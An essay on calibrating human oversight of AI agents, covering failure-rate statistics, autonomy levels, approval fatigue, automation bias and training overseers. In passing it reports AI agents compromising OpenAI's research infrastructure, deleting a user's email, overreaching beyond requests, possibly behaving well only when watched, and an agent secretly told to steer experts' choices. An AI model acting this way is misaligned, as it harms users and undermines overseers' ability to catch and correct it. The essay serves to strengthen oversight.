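A more capable model isn't enough reason to check less. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to work without its user, and argue that developers can choose this separately from the agent's capabilities. A developer can have a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a simple agent that only does arithmetic run unattended. They also reject the idea that more autonomy makes an agent better.

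The stronger justification is the value-of-intervention rule, which lets an overseer drop a check once the loss it prevents no longer justifies the attention it takes. Some checks may catch nothing. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can earn money on its own once a user clicks a simple approval, which is about as risky as an agent that needs no approval.

Someone also has to be able to notice and undo a failure at the new level. A bookkeeping company that stops approving payments needs to check them against bank statements instead and know how to recall a transfer. Decisions that belong to a person, such as whether to make an exception for a bereaved customer, shouldn't move up however good the record is.

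Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to find the least human involvement an agent needs to perform well enough. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, they run it again with a person who only approves or rejects, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent passes.

This tests the right thing, because it compares the same agent with and without each kind of help. However, a success threshold treats all failures alike. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time would pass a 95% threshold whether its failures are clumsy sentences or payments to criminals.

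### What a clean record proves

Most managers will rely on the agent's record instead. If an agent fails on a share p of its tasks, and each task is independent of the others, the chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

For an agent that fails 1% of the time, the chance of 300 clean tasks in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Such a run would therefore be surprising if the failure rate were 1%, and even more surprising if it were higher. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the "rule of three":

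95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean tasks the bound is 3 / 300, or 1%.

The bound is the highest failure rate that wouldn't make the record very surprising, and the true rate could be lower, even zero. An agent that fails once in 200 tasks still has a 22% chance of completing 300 without a failure, so the manager can't distinguish it from a perfect agent by this record alone. A single failure among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the manager would then need a total of about 470 tasks, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

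Combining the rule of three with the cost of checking shows how long a record the manager needs. If a check catches every failure, the overseer can safely drop it when:

n > 3 × loss per failure / cost of one check

The manager of the small firm pays 300 invoices a month, and checking one takes a minute, worth €1.

| Loss per failure | Clean payments needed | Time at 300 a month |
|---|---|---|
| €20 | 60 | 6 days |
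| €100 | 300 | 1 month |
| €4,800 | 14,400 | 4 years |
| €50,000 | 150,000 | Over 41 years |

A duplicate payment costs perhaps €100 worth of time if the supplier returns the money, so one clean month is enough to justify checking less. If the €4,800 never comes back, the manager needs four clean years. This standard is cautious because the real failure rate is probably below the bound, but it shows that a clean record is weak evidence about rare and severe failures.

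Suppose the agent would pay a fake €50,000 bill once in every 5,000 invoices. It would still have a 94% chance of handling its first 300 without a failure. The manager would then see a perfect month and stop checking, even though the expected loss is €10 per invoice, ten times the cost of checking it.

Making failures cheaper is usually quicker than waiting for a longer record. If the bank refuses any payment above €500 without the manager's approval, a failure below the limit can cost at most €500, and the agent needs 1,500 clean payments, or five months. Holding payments until the evening could shorten that further, because more of them could be recovered. A larger company collects evidence faster. The bookkeeping company would reach 14,400 payments in about two weeks, but its staff would have to spend 240 hours checking them.

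**What counts as a clean task.** The rule works only if someone would have noticed a failure. If the manager's checks catch half of the agent's mistakes, the upper bound on its error rate after 300 apparently clean payments is 2%, not 1%. Payments the manager approved without reading don't count as clean.

The tasks also have to resemble future ones. Three hundred bills from the same five suppliers are good evidence of how an agent will handle those suppliers' bills, but not a sixth supplier's. For example, OpenClaw managed a test inbox for weeks before it deleted Yue's real email.

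An agent might also behave well only while people are checking. No number of checked tasks can rule this out, because the rule of three assumes the agent behaves the same way after the checks stop. Feng and colleagues ask how a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, could exploit a user's inattention to gain more autonomy.

**Changing an agent's model resets the count.** The old model's 300 clean tasks are little evidence about mistakes that only the new model makes. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra about two months later, on November 18. A firm that switched models every two months and paid 300 invoices a month would have at most 600 payments to count per version, too few to show a failure rate below 0.5%, however well the agents worked.

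New tools and environments can have the same effect. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates", which state the highest level of autonomy an agent can operate at. To get one, a developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it involves its user, and the body would run its own tests. A change to the agent's model, prompts, tools or environment could invalidate the certificate, though renewal might be quick after a minor change. A certificate would show that an agent asks for approval as promised, but not that it does the work correctly.

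A firm can avoid starting every count from zero by saving the last 300 invoices with their correct outcomes and running each new version on a copy before giving it access to the bank account. This catches mistakes the new model makes on familiar bills, but gives less protection against whatever suppliers or criminals send next.

### Trusting an agent with a task

The same agents can be reliable at one task and poor at another. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded without human help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. The estimate was 35% for launching those runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

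The simple average of the three is 46%, which isn't representative of any of them. An overseer who based a single level of checking on that average would spend too much time on the monitoring and too little on the serving code.

Between August and October, the agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Even work that looked complete could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

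Success rates alone don't determine the right level of human involvement. An agent that fails at a fifth of its monitoring tasks isn't reliable enough to work unchecked, but people could reasonably let it monitor overnight if a separate alarm catches crashes. A 69% success rate may be fine for draft messages, which a person can fix before sending.

A rising success rate isn't always a reason to promote an agent either. OpenAI warns, according to Infobae, that some of the improvement since March may come from researchers delegating different tasks. If they learn to hand over only easy tasks, the rate rises without the agent getting better at hard ones.

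For these reasons, a manager should grant autonomy task by task. The invoice agent might sort bills with occasional audits and pay known suppliers unless something looks odd, but need approval for each new supplier. A person could still handle changes to a supplier's bank details, because criminals often request such changes.

Some evidence about an agent carries over between tasks, mostly evidence of its faults. A manager who sees an agent sort invoices well learns little about how well it would repair a web shop. But if the agent invents a result or ignores an order to stop in one task, it could do the same in any other.

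### Moving back down

On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the system that ran its training environments, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Some work resumed under stronger controls, while other work stayed paused.

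On August 7, early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions on that model alone. In the following week, the computing power used for this kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased use on other models offset about 85% of the drop. Total activity therefore fell only slightly, and work moved to models under looser rules. A company that demotes one agent should check where its tasks go.

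A manager should write the rules for moving an agent down before moving it up, because people are tempted to explain away a failure as bad luck, especially if the agent has been saving everyone time.

One severe failure should be enough to bring back human approval. If the invoice agent pays a criminal, the manager should immediately require approval for every payment, and then look for the cause. Once someone has fixed the cause, the count of clean payments starts again from zero, because the earlier ones came from an agent that had the fault all along.

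Reacting to every minor failure would cause too many false alarms. Suppose the manager accepts a failure rate of 1% and checks 30 random payments a month. An agent with that failure rate will still show at least one failure in 26% of months. If the manager moves an agent down only after at least two failures in a month, this agent moves down in about 4% of months, while one with a 10% failure rate moves down in 82%. An agent with a 5% failure rate would not be moved down in more than half of months, so the manager should also add up the failures over a longer period.

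The manager needs to keep taking those samples for as long as the agent has its freedom. Without them, the only new evidence after the promotion comes from failures that customers or suppliers report.

An agent should also move down when its model, tools or kind of task changes, and stay there until it has passed new tests. How many agents should move down depends on the cause. A missing rule about reminders affects only the invoice agent, but if the model misreads dates, every agent that runs on it should lose some freedom.

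Moving agents back down the pyramid requires more people. If a faulty update means that six busy agents need approval again on the same morning, their requests could take up all of one overseer's time. A firm that has kept only enough staff to handle exceptions would have to stop some of the agents, slow them down, or bring in people who still know how to do the checks.

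## What happens when people check less

When people stop approving each action, they miss any problems they would have caught. Many Claude Code users were probably catching very little, because they had stopped reading the prompts they approved. The largest measurements come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, but several independent studies also show people approving work they should have stopped.

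### Why experienced users interrupt more

In figures Anthropic published in February 2026, experienced users of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with 20% for newcomers, yet they also interrupted the agent more. The company sees this as a shift from approving actions to watching the agent. A new user can refuse an unwanted command at the approval prompt, but someone who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt the agent instead.

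Anthropic raises two other explanations that fit the same figures. Experienced users may hand over harder tasks, which need more human input no matter how closely they watch. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some newcomers may have approved each action only because they hadn't changed the setting.

The users probably differ too. The study covered accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Many of these heavy users are probably professional programmers, while the newcomers include people who tried the product for a weekend and gave up. Part of the difference may therefore come from which people kept using the product.

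Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In 17% of them the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14% the person had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves.

The agent's own questions can make up for some of the missing checks. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than people interrupted it. But Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

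People also seem to check less where the work is harder. In software that other companies built on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

Results can improve even as people intervene less. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The company released better models during those months, so the staff may have had less to correct.

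### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many approval prompts. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, 13 times the rate for single commands, so they are willing to say no. The comparison is imperfect, because rejecting a plan may only mean that the person wants the work done differently.

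Approval prompts also give people less to judge than plans do. In most commercial products, a prompt shows a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), while a plan explains what the agent intends to do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a file called setup.py. The command looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. The paper analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and identifies problems with human review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do.

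Many people respond by getting rid of the permission prompts. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss a prompt, and only three read prompts carefully. Among Claude Code users, 62% had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

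Some of these users may have decided to watch the agent instead, and others may just have wanted the prompts to stop. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving, rather than increasing trust in the agent.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

To measure how much people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

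The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

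If people had reviewed every command as well, they and the check together would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. People caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. The commands that got past the check therefore tended to get past people too. A second reviewer adds more when they know something the first doesn't, like a manager who remembers paying the supplier last week.

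People also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. An overseer whose ten agents each make 20 requests an hour would reach 50 prompts in 15 minutes. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when each tester would see the dangerous command. If it didn't, some of the decline could come from differences between testers rather than fatigue.

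The testers had no stake in the code, so developers guarding their own projects might do better. But the danger was obvious and the testers knew they were in an evaluation, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study when it announced that auto mode would become the default on most of its plans.

Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In the February data, people turned to automatic approval as they gained experience, but new users now start with an automatic check in place of most permission prompts.

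That check did somewhat worse on real mistakes. In an earlier test, Anthropic gave it 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the check missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. In August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

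### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use of Claude Code in May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety software had already flagged for review, from accounts that allowed the company to use their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

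This supports the test results, but users chose their own mode. A developer who follows Anthropic's advice will approve actions by hand when working on live systems, where a mistake does the most damage. Manual sessions could then involve more serious harm even if manual approval made each one safer.

The percentages also leave out all the sessions that the software didn't flag. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the software flags 100 in manual mode and 500 in auto mode. Applying the two percentages gives about six manual sessions with serious harm and 12 in auto mode, so auto mode could lead to more harm overall despite its lower percentage. To find out which mode leads to more harm, the company would have to assign users to a mode at random and count serious harm across all their sessions.

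### When the prompts are easy to read

People do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones.

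There were only 18 prompts, and they described each action in plain language. More than a third showed something the user hadn't requested, so people had good reason to keep reading. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, saw a single dangerous command in a whole session. The results are compatible but measure different things. Most of Yan's unrequested actions were mild, and some participants may have been happy to have the lounge pass.

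In a second group, a model allowed routine actions and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions, and participants approved them 46% of the time. An automatic check that only asks a person can therefore detect a problem without preventing it. Claude Code's auto mode usually blocks a flagged action, and the agent must then find another way or ask the user. It returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

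The third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They therefore still made most decisions when an action came up, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. This group blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions overall, the worst result of the three. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so an overseer's sense of control is a poor guide to how many unrequested actions they block.

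### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without enough checking. Unlike approval fatigue, which builds up over many prompts, it can affect the first one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms: people overlook problems the system didn't flag, and they act on its incorrect advice. For example, a manager might not look for a duplicate payment because the invoice agent didn't mention one, or might approve the duplicate because the agent proposed it.

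The strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked data labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Approval prompts also make objecting harder than agreeing, because clicking yes takes a second and a proper objection requires an explanation.

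Stakes and expertise may matter even more. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. All four studied experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake or expertise in the tasks and earned more by finishing quickly. This difference is the best reason to doubt that professional developers would miss as much as Anthropic's paid testers did.

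Two experiments from 2026 weaken that objection. According to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome and two colleagues gave 3,132 people hard questions and deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while people's confidence nearly doubled. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

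In the other experiment, three Anthropic researchers asked 50 experienced analysts to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms with the help of Claude Code, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. The analysts had to make four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. For each choice, the researchers secretly told the agent to argue for one option, picked at random, without distorting the data.

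The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. When they had already stated a preference, they switched in 60% of cases if the agent argued against it and in 6% if the agent agreed. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% credited the agent.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and TecnoAndroid points out that the researchers had set the agents up to persuade. The influence on the final recommendation was also weaker. 54% of analysts recommended expanding the programme to all farms when the agent favoured it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured a different approach. Still, an overseer who adopts the agent's reasoning so readily is unlikely to notice when it is wrong.

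Claude Code's automatic check receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive one can't lead to a bad decision, whereas a human reviewer usually reads the explanation first.

### Reviewing finished work

Approving prompts is only one kind of oversight. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found at least four kinds: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. A developer who turns off the prompts can still do all of these, so Anthropic's test of prompts doesn't measure how well that developer oversees an agent overall.

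But reviews of finished work can also become less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient about all code.

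Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains the increase in approval better than earned trust does, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. Better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, which weakens this argument, and the study did not measure whether the agents' code improved.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers tasks with a coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes wrong in a way that the supplied tests didn't detect. The researchers had planted the errors, so they knew which code was faulty. The programmers knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

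Experience with agents made no measurable difference, but programming skill did. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although each group had only six or seven people. This complicates the optimistic reading of the February data. People who have used Claude Code for hundreds of sessions may know better when to interrupt it, but that practice alone may not help them find an error that looks like good work.

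Visible failures made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are small, but an agent that usually succeeds may give its overseer little reason to stay alert between failures.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into the repair, but a proper check clearly takes longer than clicking to approve. An overseer who spends three seconds on each of 100 prompts uses five minutes and will probably miss most of the dangerous ones. If an automatic check handles 98 of them, the overseer can spend two and a half minutes on each of the remaining two in the same total time.

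## Training people to supervise flexibly

Flexible supervision means changing how closely you watch an agent as the work changes. At 9:00 a manager may be following three agents through their logs. At 9:20 one agent's repair of the web shop goes wrong, and the manager spends half an hour on that agent alone, reading each change before it takes effect, then returns to the logs. The amount of checking also changes over weeks. A manager who reads only a sample of the customer replies might go back to reading all of them when the reply agent gets a new model.

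Working closely with one agent leaves the other two unwatched. Before turning to the web shop, the manager can hold outgoing payments and draft replies so that neither agent can do harm in the meantime. A manager who forgets this unintentionally moves both agents up the pyramid for half an hour.

People don't always adjust in the right direction. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cites an experiment in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busy simulated cockpit. Automation therefore helped most when people were busy. But in another study, operators left most of the work to the computer when things were quiet and overrode it much more often when they were busy. Switching from watching to controlling also takes time, even when people choose when to switch.

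### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's paper is about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, often because they consider people unreliable. The operator gets whatever is left, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from a machine requires skill, but the machine now does the routine work that used to keep operators in practice. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may handle the plant like a beginner. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual actions, so they should be more skilled than average. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

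A manager can quickly lose practice at fixing mistakes as an agent improves. If the invoice agent gets 5% of 300 monthly invoices wrong and the manager catches every mistake, the manager has 15 to sort out each month. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the manager gets about one every three months and will be much less prepared for the next failure.

### How well the argument fits AI agents

Overseers of AI agents get many of the hardest cases, because agents pass on the invoices they can't match. But agents also make simple mistakes that they don't flag, such as the €4,800 duplicate, which any trainee bookkeeper could have recognised. The overseer therefore has to solve difficult problems and also find simple mistakes in work that is mostly correct.

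Only part of the argument about fading skills applies to overseeing AI agents. Without practice, an operator who controls a plant by hand loses the feel for how far and how fast to adjust it, but recalling a bank transfer takes no such dexterity. The overseer's knowledge is more at risk, because people most easily remember what they use often. Bainbridge also argues that people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and that they won't understand or remember much of what they hear in a classroom. A manager who has read about bookkeeping but has always left the books to an agent would have the same problem.

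Overseers also need to know the current state of the work. Plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone overseeing several agents needs time to catch up each time they switch from one agent to another.

Another step in the argument is weaker for AI agents. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. With agents, checking the results is often enough. A firm can see from its bank statement that an agent paid a bill twice, without knowing how the agent reached its decision. Checking results helps much less when the agent produces a research plan or a legal strategy, because the results may not appear for months.

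Firms that use AI agents also have a reason for training that plant managers didn't have. An operator could study the same plant for years, but an agent may get a new model every two months, so the overseer's knowledge of the agent's usual mistakes can go out of date even if the overseer forgets nothing.

### Evidence of skill loss

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

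The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors were very experienced, with over 2,000 colonoscopies each. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and an association with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

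This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered the detection rate. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same.

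The training doctors need depends on whether they have lost a skill or changed their habits. Those who have lost a skill need practice, but those who have come to rely on the marks on the screen may only need to search more actively when the marks are missing.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

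| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once people stop using the system. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they had little reason to depend on it. In addition, the Norwegian count excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, and a less attentive doctor might miss more of those.

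Like the Polish doctors, someone who supervises flexibly keeps moving between work with AI and work without it. An overseer who handles only exceptions may get less practice than the doctors in both studies, who still did every examination themselves. Neither study tested what happens when people give up the routine work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. The risk is serious enough to justify some regular practice, but no one can yet say how much skill an overseer of AI agents will lose, or how fast.

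### What overseers need to learn

Overseers need at least five skills. For the manager of the three agents, they might look like this:

| Skill | What the manager should be able to do |
|---|---|
| Knowing the work | Match a month's invoices to the bank statement without the agent |
| Knowing how agents fail | Describe each agent's likely mistakes and where they would show up |
| Specifying tasks | Write rules for reminders, duplicates and new suppliers before they cause trouble |
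| Dividing attention | Decide which of two waiting agents to help first, and make the other one safe to leave |
| Taking over | Stop an agent, find the cause, undo the damage and restart it |

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the largest study of who directs agents successfully, suggests that knowing the work is especially important. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated the person's expertise in the task, from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert by telling the agent exactly which rules a bookkeeping program had to enforce.

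A session counted as a verified success if the person achieved their goal and the transcript contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher had them in 28% to 33%. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

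Profession made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success rate of 34%, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. A typical expert's prompt led to 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice's, so being able to specify a task well should also lengthen neglect time.

These results don't prove that expertise caused the success. Claude judged both from the same transcript, and someone whose session goes smoothly may look more expert than they are. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work and similar estimated value, which rules out some other explanations, but it couldn't see whether people used what the sessions produced. It also analyzed each session separately, so the results don't show who is good at dividing attention among several agents.

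Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate. This is encouraging for firms because they can teach a working knowledge of bookkeeping much faster than mastery. But finding errors may take more knowledge than completing a task. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed far more of the hidden errors than beginners did.

### Practising with failures

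Warning people that a system can fail is much less effective than letting them experience a failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey taught engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automatic aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half of them experienced a failure during training, when the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten faults.

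In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault later, both groups had already experienced a miss, and they did about equally well.

The training did not help when the aid failed in a different way, by naming the wrong fault. This happened at the end, and 74% of the students followed the aid's advice, with almost no difference between the groups. One in five of those who followed it had looked at all the readings that showed the aid was wrong. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Students then checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the system any more closely while the aid was silent.

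An overseer of AI agents should therefore practise with each important kind of failure. For example, a manager who has seen an invoice agent pay a bill twice without an alert may still believe the agent's convincing explanation for a payment to a criminal. Only 23 students completed the experiment. They took the test in the same session as the training, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts.

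However, the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, even in experts. This is compatible with the spacecraft experiment if training reduces missed errors but doesn't eliminate them. In that experiment, nearly a fifth of the students who had practised with failures still missed the tenth fault. So a firm that trains its overseers well still needs the payment limit in the bank's software.

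### Planting test items in real work

Airports give their security staff practice during normal shifts. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes systems that add recorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of passengers' bags, a practice many countries require. When a screener spots an added threat, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Some of the added images look unrealistic, though, which could make the practice less useful.

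*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted items help people find real ones. In one experiment, students searched for a letter T among shapes that resembled an L. Only one display in ten contained a T, and people often miss targets this rare. When the researchers mixed 50 planted Ts with 250 ordinary displays and gave feedback after each planted T, the students found more of the real Ts, and false alarms stayed rare.

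In a second experiment, students searched for both a T and an O, and improved more on the letter that was planted more often. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students were more likely to look towards shapes like the planted ones, but didn't inspect more of the display. The improvement seemed to come from the impression that targets were common, not from the feedback alone.

Searching for letters is much simpler than reviewing an agent's work, but if the result carries over, planting duplicate invoices would help a manager notice duplicates and might do little to help them notice changed bank details. The test items would also have to be frequent. In the first experiment, one display in six was a planted T, so a single fake invoice a month might not make much difference.

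Bainbridge warns against making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator will stop trusting it. A firm can avoid this loss of trust by telling overseers that it plants errors and revealing each one right after they decide. It also needs to keep any planted invoice from reaching the bank. Anthropic solved a similar problem in its test of dangerous commands by changing only the text on the screen.

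### Drills and regular manual work

To maintain operators' skills, Bainbridge suggests letting them control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. A very simple simulator can teach how a process normally behaves, but only a realistic one can teach fast and accurate reactions.

No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so drills should also teach people to investigate unfamiliar problems with the information they have. Teaching them only to follow written procedures would not prepare them for the job, because the firm keeps a person there to deal with what the procedures don't cover.

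These are arguments rather than measurements, but airport screening offers some support for repeated practice. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports that several studies have shown screeners need computer-based training at the start and at regular intervals to reach and keep a high detection rate.

Some people want to do the work manually. At one automated plant that Bainbridge mentions, operators working at night turned off the automation and ran the process by hand unless a manager was there. Watching the machine was boring but carried a lot of responsibility, and it gave the operators no chance to learn or keep the skills they needed for it.

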